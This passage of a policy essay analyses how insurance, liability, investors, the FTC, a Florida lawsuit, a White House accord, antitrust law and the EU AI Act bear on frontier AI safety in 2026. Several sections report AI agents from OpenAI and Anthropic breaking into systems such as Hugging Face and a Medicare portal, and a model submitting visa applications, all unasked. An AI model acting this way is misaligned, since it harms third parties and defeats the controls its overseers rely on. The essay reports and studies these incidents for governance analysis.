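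Insurers have responded partly by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted broader ones. Other companies sell cover for AI. Munich Re has for several years covered AI products that fail to perform as promised, and in 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering similar cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. These products mainly deal with ordinary failures in the businesses that sell or use AI. Anthropic warns investors that losses from the largest risks could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance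 Capacity* (2026).

### The nuclear industry's shared fund

Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when no insurer would fully cover a major reactor accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws lessons for AI from that industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and later amended, the operator of a large reactor site must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The two layers total about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do.

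Five AI developers could match the nuclear utilities' $16 billion fund by promising $3.2 billion each, which the richest could easily afford. Victims could then collect more than a single financially weak developer owns. The developers would also have a financial reason to check on one another, as the utilities do.

But sharing the bill weakens each company's incentive to take care. If the two labs in the example split all damages equally, each pays *L*/2 after any disaster, whichever lab caused it. This has the same effect as a higher *D*, and *L* would have to exceed about 933, instead of 175, for care to be a lab's best choice whatever its rival did. A shared fund for AI would therefore need another incentive for care, such as premiums that depend on each developer's conduct or inspectors who can demand changes. The nuclear industry has both, but its legal cap also weakens the incentive,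 because operators are not liable for damages above $16 billion.

### What investors price

Investors might punish a careless developer without waiting for a court. Economists would normally test this with an event study, which compares a company's share price after an incident with the price predicted from the wider market. Frontier AI has offered few chances to do this, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private during the security incidents of summer 2026 and AI is only part of what Google and Meta sell. In the best-known case, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost roughly $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot making a factual error. The error harmed nobody but suggested that Google was falling behind, so the fall in value is not good evidence that investors punish carelessness.

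In its listing documents, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The filing devotes 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026). The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

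The length is weak evidence of candour about safety. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later sue over an omission, and in Mills's chart the figure for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, is 50,400 words. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment problems mostly as ordinary ones, and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also told investors added safety testing could hurt its competitive position, and by Mowshowitz's account it said it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI.

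Even so, Anthropic expected investors to value it highly. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that a leaked draft had already combined the existential warning with a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it evidently expected to be able to raise capital despite the delay.

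Investors have reasons to care about accidents short of extinction. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst describes AI systems that go out of control as an operational risk that grows as they gain more autonomy, and that could hurt shareholders through legal liability or tighter regulation. On this view, investors respond to courts and regulators, so they have little risk to price in where those are weak. Extinction is a special case because it would make every investment worthless, so nobody could profit from having avoided the company that caused it.

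Shareholders who want more caution might not be able to get it. Mowshowitz writes that a special class of share lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. This also protects the founders from shareholders who want less caution, so its effect on safety depends on how cautious the founders are.

### Two tests of existing law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can investigate AI developers under its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs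 and changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). A company can therefore face some of these costs before anyone has shown that it broke the law.

A ban on deception can give a voluntary promise some legal force. If a developer advertises a safeguard and secretly drops it, the FTC can argue that it misled its customers. But the developer can reduce that risk by promising less, and the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. The probe's effect on safety also depends on how developers think the FTC chooses its targets, because being careful protects a company less if it expects to be targeted for political reasons. Anthropic had told investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government.

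The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, goes further, with ten claims against OpenAI that include unfair practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters while OpenAI advertised it as safe. It also names Altman personally, and an executive who could lose his own money has a reason to be careful whether or not the company stays solvent. OpenAI tried to keep the case in federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

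The state wants damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the amount at stake depends heavily on how a court counts violations. According to the complaint, tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 50,000 children, the penalties could reach $500 million, or about 0.04% of the valuation OpenAI was seeking. Counting one for each of three million users would bring the maximum to $30 billion, as much as OpenAI was trying to raise.

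On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards while the case continues. In the motion, quoted in *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he argued that OpenAI's leaders had themselves asked government "to tie them to the mast". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that it wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The reply is self-serving, but an injunction does bind only the defendant, so OpenAI would have to stop while its rivals carried on.

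### Harms without a claimant, or without a defendant

Liability, insurance and investor pressure work best when a victim knows what happened, can trace it to a developer and suffers a loss the developer can pay for. A customer who receives dangerous medical advice from a chatbot may meet all these conditions. Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors of this kind. In it, making the AI provider liable for accidents changes the results little, probably because the fees between the provider and its business customers already pass along much of the cost.

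Developers are harder to hold liable when a user uses the model to harm someone else. In one suit, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes her reply to OpenAI's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protects it. If that defence succeeded widely, developers would pay for little of the harm that people do with a model's words. Victims of a cyberattack may not learn which model the attacker used, and the developer holds most of the records that would show it.

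Some harms are spread too thinly for any one person to sue over. Florida alleges in its complaint that users have lost critical thinking skills, which might be a small loss for each person but a large one across millions. A state can sue on behalf of all of them, but it still has to prove that the product caused the loss.

American courts have little power over a foreign developer with no assets in the United States, especially if it releases model weights that anyone can download. The victim of an attack that used such a model may have nobody to sue if they cannot find the attacker. Stricter liability in the United States would therefore raise costs for American developers but not for some of their foreign competitors, unless other countries adopted similar rules and enforced one another's judgments.

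## The White House accord and the proposal to slow down together

In January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if every rival paused too, and in February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone. Both positions left open how rivals might arrange to slow down together. Proposals for doing so came in the second half of the year. By then, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, had repeatedly broken into systems that nobody had asked them to touch.

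### The incidents of summer 2026

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A large group of OpenAI's agents breached its systems during attacks unrelated to their assigned task. In his September essay, Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

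In June another OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by the 16th of that month, most from May or June.

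Much of what followed in the United States was self-imposed. The developers published cases that outsiders might never have discovered, and in August METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. This is an achievement for self-regulation, since companies usually have a commercial reason to keep such cases quiet. But in the Medicare case, the victim did not learn of the breach for about three months, and victims cannot limit the damage from a breach they don't know about.

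The published cases are also a poor basis for comparing companies. OpenAI's longer list could reflect worse behaviour, more use of agents or a greater willingness to disclose, and the companies did not all count the same kinds of event. A customer who chose the developer with the shortest list might punish the most candid one.

### A letter from staff and a plan from Amodei

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building the next AI. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. The signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow AI down, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. They signed as individuals,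 so the letter committed none of their employers, and signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice for an employee than resigning.

Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face breach showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the breach had been its own. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

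1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models, as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

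Embedded evaluators come first because they could check whether developers keep the later promises, even for unreleased models. Karpf's objection that bank supervisors have legal authority still applies, because a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave.

Amodei thinks critics of a pause in 2023 were right to ask what developers would do with the time, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now considers current models an almost endless source of such lessons, and believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing depends on a similar assumption, since safety knowledge in it advances at a fixed rate however fast capabilities grow. If researchers instead learn mostly from each new generation of models, slowing AI development also slows safety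 research, and pacing helps less. Amodei's argument therefore depends on researchers still having much to learn from existing models. The summer's incidents make this plausible, since developers were still investigating unexpected behaviour months later.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the September call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Supporting coordination commits a company to little, because it does not have to slow down unless the coordination happens. The commitment in the essay bound only Anthropic, and it covered evaluators rather than the speed of development. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, and acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging".

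### What the six companies signed

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The document, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

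The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

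| Layer in the accord | What the company should do | Date agreed in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
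| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls and monitoring work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure someone fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores all four layers, and the signatories named nobody to enforce it. None of the layers limits how fast a company may advance or sets a level of danger at which it should stop. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies signed this document about checking their own controls two months after some of their employees had asked for tools to pace AI, and weeks after several of their leaders had called for a slowdown.

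Under the accord, auditors assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose one developer's filter is designed to stop 99% of dangerous requests and stops 97%, while another's is designed to stop 60% and stops 61%. An auditor applying the words strictly would fail the first company and pass the second. Common standards would solve this problem, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop them. But given the December dates, each company will set its own minimum standards first.

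Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already followed several of the practices. For example, OpenAI had internal controls before the Hugging Face breach, but they failed to contain the model. The signatories that had done the least probably have to change the most to follow the accord. An outside audit and a board committee could be a larger change at xAI, which received an F in the summer's AI Safety Index, than at Anthropic.

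People who prefer light regulation had reasons to welcome the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, while leaving other questions about governing frontier AI open. The signatories also accepted that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, and committed to them whether or not that happens. However, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* interprets the outcome as the United States sticking to self-regulation.

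On the same day, Senate opponents blocked a bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that included a 45-day rule on access to frontier models. Unlike the accord, a rule with legal force could require rivals to wait too, so that nobody lost sales by waiting. If it delayed every release by the full 45 days, the developer in the first testing example would pay $7.5 million in wages and computing, less than the $9 million that testing would save it.

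### Auditors and evaluators at work

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders. Its first action followed another incident. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

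The task force's leaders then warned every AI company that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches and similar problems. This goes further than the accord's text, under which reports go to a company's own board. It would also address the delay in the Medicare case, at least for American victims. The warning came without new rules, and Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that officials discussed none at the task force's first official meeting on 15 October. They did adopt a charter, which gave them until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers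 on three subjects, including "model control and accountability".

On 3 December the task force's leaders met the six companies and settled the dates for the accord. SpaceX now took part in place of xAI, which it owns. The dates make the companies' promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan notes, so a company could meet every December date without anyone having examined a model.

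The quality of the auditors matters as much as their number. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who heads the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would profit if the government required accreditation. But the two-lab example shows that the problem is real.

With *D* = 120, a lab in that example should work carefully only if it is at least 88% sure that its rival will too. Suppose it starts out 70% sure and then learns that an auditor has passed the rival. If the auditor always passes careful labs and wrongly passes 20% of fast ones, the lab's confidence rises to

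0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 92%,

and it works carefully. If the auditor wrongly passes half of the fast labs, its confidence rises only to 82%, and it works fast. With these numbers, an auditor has to catch about two-thirds of fast labs before a pass makes a rival slow down. The rival also has to learn the result. Under the accord the auditor reports to the audited company's board, so even an excellent audit might tell competitors nothing.

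Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Amodei writes in his November essay that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, and METR's review of its risk report shows that outsiders with access to private data will contradict it in public. By early December the other five signatories had agreed to dates for hiring auditors, who may have much less access than embedded evaluators.

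### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it hard for developers to slow down together by contract, which would be the obvious way to do it. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

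If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to release stronger models for six months, their customers would have to keep using the old ones, and the companies would stop competing on what customers care about most. A court could well regard this as a limit on output. The government can prosecute the companies and the executives involved, and customers who prove they lost money can claim three times the amount. A general counsel might therefore advise against a pact even if the chance of losing in court were small.

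The companies could defend slowing down together as a safety measure by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court answered that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, and that competitors could not decide for themselves that competition was bad for the public.

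The legal risk depends on what rivals do together:

| Conduct | Likely position under US antitrust law |
| --- | --- |
| One developer decides alone to delay a model | Lawful |
| Several developers ask Congress to impose a delay on all of them | Generally protected, as political speech |
| Developers set common safety standards or share test methods | Depends on the balance of benefits and harm to competition |
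| Developers agree with each other how long to delay their models | High risk of being unlawful |
| Developers carry out a delay that a federal statute imposes | Lawful |

The accord mostly falls in the first and third rows, so its signatories can probably meet about standards without much legal risk. The second step of Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of progress, which fall in the fourth row. An agreement can be illegal even if officials take part in it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the tacit approval of government employees gave oil companies no immunity. A federal case against the task force's work is less likely because the FTC's chairman is a member, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

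Congress could remove the obstacle with a waiver, a statute exempting defined kinds of cooperation. Depending on its wording, the waiver could let developers agree on a capability threshold, show each other evidence of how close they were to it, hold back together when one of them reached it, and penalise a company that broke the agreement. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which Thomas suggested for safety standards, might offer narrower protection sooner. A waiver would not require cooperation, so a developer that preferred to race could still refuse to sign. The waiver would also need matching decisions abroad, because competition authorities in the EU and elsewhere apply their own laws to agreements that affect their markets.

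Critics call such a waiver cover for a cartel. Suppose three developers each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to stop their customers from leaving for the other two. If all three skip that model, each saves $10 billion and keeps its customers, who go on paying for an older product. The agreement might also reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it would be profitable even if there were no risk, so outsiders could not tell from the companies' willingness to sign whether they believed in the danger. Choi and colleagues also found that rivals can release a system too late as well as too early, so a pact that helps when firms are racing recklessly would do harm when they are already too slow.

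A cartel can hold back safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. Each company had less reason to install the controls if it knew that no rival would do so first. If AI developers agreed on a common safety standard, they might likewise stop competing to exceed it.

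A waiver could reduce these dangers by excluding prices and customers, expiring after a fixed period, and requiring a regulator to approve each delay and attend the meetings. But the more the regulator decides, the less the companies need an agreement. A government that can judge how long a delay should last could impose the delay on every developer, including those that would refuse to sign, without creating an antitrust problem.

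### A speed limit in law, and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's November essay outlines federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier development in general. The government could block risky training, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days would apply to every frontier developer in the country. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

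David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. The simplest way this can happen is through fixed costs. If audits, evaluators and paperwork cost each developer $100 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $1 billion. The larger company might therefore welcome the rule even if it didn't improve safety.

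Amodei had already written in September that Anthropic supported regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture. In November he answered doubts about the company's sincerity by saying that Anthropic had begun to follow parts of the framework on its own, and so was taking on some of the burden before its competitors. This is decent evidence that the company believes in the measures, but it does not settle the charge of capture, because a company can sincerely believe in a rule that also benefits it. The content of the rule is a better guide to whether the charge is fair. A duty that applies only to frontier models exempts most start-ups and mainly burdens companies rich enough to train such models, though it might still discourage a start-up that hoped to join them.

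Anthropic is not the only large company that wants binding rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate on whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft did not sign the accord. But like Anthropic, it is an incumbent that could absorb the cost of regulation, so its support need not persuade Sacks's supporters.

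The waiting period might also change the leader's advantage, because it affects the leader first. Suppose a leading developer finishes a new model on day 0 and a rival finishes an equally good one on day 90. Each needs 120 days to build its next model with the help of the last. Under the rule, each must wait 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, before starting the next model.

| Day on which each model is finished | First | Second | Third |
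| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader, no rule | 0 | 120 | 240 |
| Rival, no rule | 90 | 210 | 330 |
| Leader under the rule | 0 | 195 | 390 |
| Rival under the rule | 90 | 285 | 480 |
| Rival exempt from the rule | 90 | 210 | 330 |

If the rule covers both, the leader stays 90 days ahead. Sacks's charge has some support here, since a rival that had learned to build faster would still catch up, but later. However, the leader's lead does not grow, and the leader gives up 150 days of progress by the third model.

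An exempt rival, such as a Chinese developer under an American law, would instead cut the leader's advantage from 90 days to 15 with the second model and finish the third 60 days before the leader. This holds only if the leader makes no other progress while it waits and the rival can build as quickly as the leader, which a developer short of chips may not be able to do. The leader would stay 90 days ahead only if the exempt rival took at least 75 days longer to build each model. This is partly why Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

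## The EU AI Act and competition between jurisdictions

An American waiting period would not bind Chinese developers, and any jurisdiction that regulates AI before its competitors do has the same problem. The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI. Its AI Act applies to every company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the EU's main leverage over them is access to its market of about 450 million people.

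### What the Act requires of model developers

The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training material, and document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it.

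Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the systemic risks. Many of these duties resemble those in the companies' own safety frameworks, but a developer cannot drop a legal duty because its rivals are careless.

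A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how to comply with the Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. For example, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, objecting in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

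A company gains little by not signing the code, because the Act still binds it. The code is stronger in this respect than the White House accord, which places no obligations on companies that don't sign.

The Commission can fine a model developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing a request for information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can demand access to a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, or take the model off the EU market.

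### The first four months of enforcement

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models that pose systemic risk got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a spokesman for the Commission said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

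OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December, it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, it said only that it was assessing the replies.

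The investigations may fail because the Act may not cover models that escape from a test, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in October thought this exemption covered the tests. But Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The Commission could argue that a developer that fails to foresee an escape has assessed its risks badly, and that the exemption does not protect tests on models already on the market.

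If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover hidden, unreleased AI models. That would be a large gap, because those models give firms an incentive to race in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis.

The AI Office is also small. By Soares's figures it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Those two teams total 72 people, while INPO sends a group of 20 to inspect a single nuclear plant. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. Until the EU can do this, developers have little reason to trust that their rivals are complying.

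### The duties that the EU postponed

The rules for models came into force on time, but the EU delayed many of the rules for uses of AI. A 2025 document from the Council of the EU gave the original dates for high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, replaced those dates. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the new ones.

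| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

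Supporters of the delay argued that the Act would hold back European companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Act also binds foreign companies that sell in Europe, but it usually affects a larger share of a European company's sales. If compliance costs 2% of affected sales, a company with 70% of its sales in the EU loses 1.4% of its revenue, while an American rival with 15% loses 0.3%.

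The US government also wanted lighter rules. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against regulation that might slow Western AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, treats such warnings as part of a wider belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that deregulation fails even as a way to win the race, because a lead gained through it doesn't last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

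That figure is good evidence that leads are short, but it also supports the other side, since a country only slightly ahead can lose its lead through a short delay. Abiri also argues that good rules speed up innovation, but some of his evidence is weak. He cites a scheme in which financial start-ups tried out products under a regulator's supervision and then raised 15% more money. Joining such a scheme is voluntary and very different from obeying a strict rule.

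The delay is only partial evidence of a race to the bottom, because the EU was not ready to apply the rules. The technical standards were late, and by March 2026 only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. The companies' letter had also asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models, which the EU refused. But those rules burden few European companies, so refusing that pause harmed European industry less than refusing the delay would have.

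American pressure may matter more once the Commission has to decide on a fine. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". If fear of tariffs left only a one-in-ten chance that the Commission would impose the maximum fine on a developer that deserved it, the expected penalty for the company with $50 billion in revenue would fall from $1.5 billion to $150 million.

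### Whether European rules spread

The EU hopes the AI Act will change how companies behave elsewhere. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies applying EU rules worldwide without any treaty, because one strict version of a product is cheaper than several. She sets five conditions for this effect. The market must be large, and the regulator must be able to enforce its rules and must want strict ones. The people the rules protect must be unable to move away, as consumers mostly are. Treating one market differently from the rest must also be costly for the company.

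The last condition holds for some AI rules but not for others. Suppose a new model earns $1 billion a month, $150 million of it in the EU, and an EU rule requires an extra month of testing before release. If the developer delays the release everywhere, it loses $1 billion. If it delays only in the EU, it loses $150 million plus perhaps $20 million to block EU users for the month, so it will delay only there.

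Suppose instead that the rule requires the developer to remove dangerous biological research from the training data, which costs $50 million. Training a second, unfiltered model for everyone else might cost $500 million, so the developer will sell the filtered one everywhere.

A rule about timing therefore spreads much less easily than a rule about how developers build the model. With these numbers, the developer would wait everywhere only if the jurisdictions with the testing rule made up more than 98% of its sales. No market is that large, so a slowdown of the kind Amodei proposes could not spread through the Brussels effect alone.

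Companies have already kept AI products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama models from companies based in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its AI features there until 2025, blaming the Digital Markets Act. These cases show that developers can treat Europe as a separate market at a tolerable cost. They are poor evidence about the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect and the disputes were mainly about data protection and competition.

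Some evidence points the other way. Six large developers signed a code that covers how they assess models they sell worldwide. But several already had safety frameworks, so it is hard to know what the code changed. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos before the Commission had the power to demand access to models, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The prospect of that power may have encouraged the offer, though Anthropic also had its own reasons to help defenders.

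### Arbitrage, fragmentation and clubs

Other governments also use regulation to pursue their own interests. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) argues that this competition forces a choice between the risk of regulatory arbitrage and the risk of fragmentation, where companies face different rules in each market.

Countries tend to face a trade-off between driving developers away and subjecting them to duplicate rules. If a country regulates only the developers on its territory, they can leave. It can prevent this by regulating every model sold there, as the EU does, but a developer selling in ten such countries has to satisfy ten regulators. If each required its own $5 million test, the developer would pay $50 million to sell in all ten. This is a minor expense for Google but could keep a start-up out of most of those markets.

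Countries could avoid both problems by adopting the same rules, and Lancieri expects those with similar interests to form clubs. If the ten countries accepted one another's tests, the developer would pay $5 million once. The club would also have more influence over outsiders, since a company that refused the test would lose access to all ten markets.

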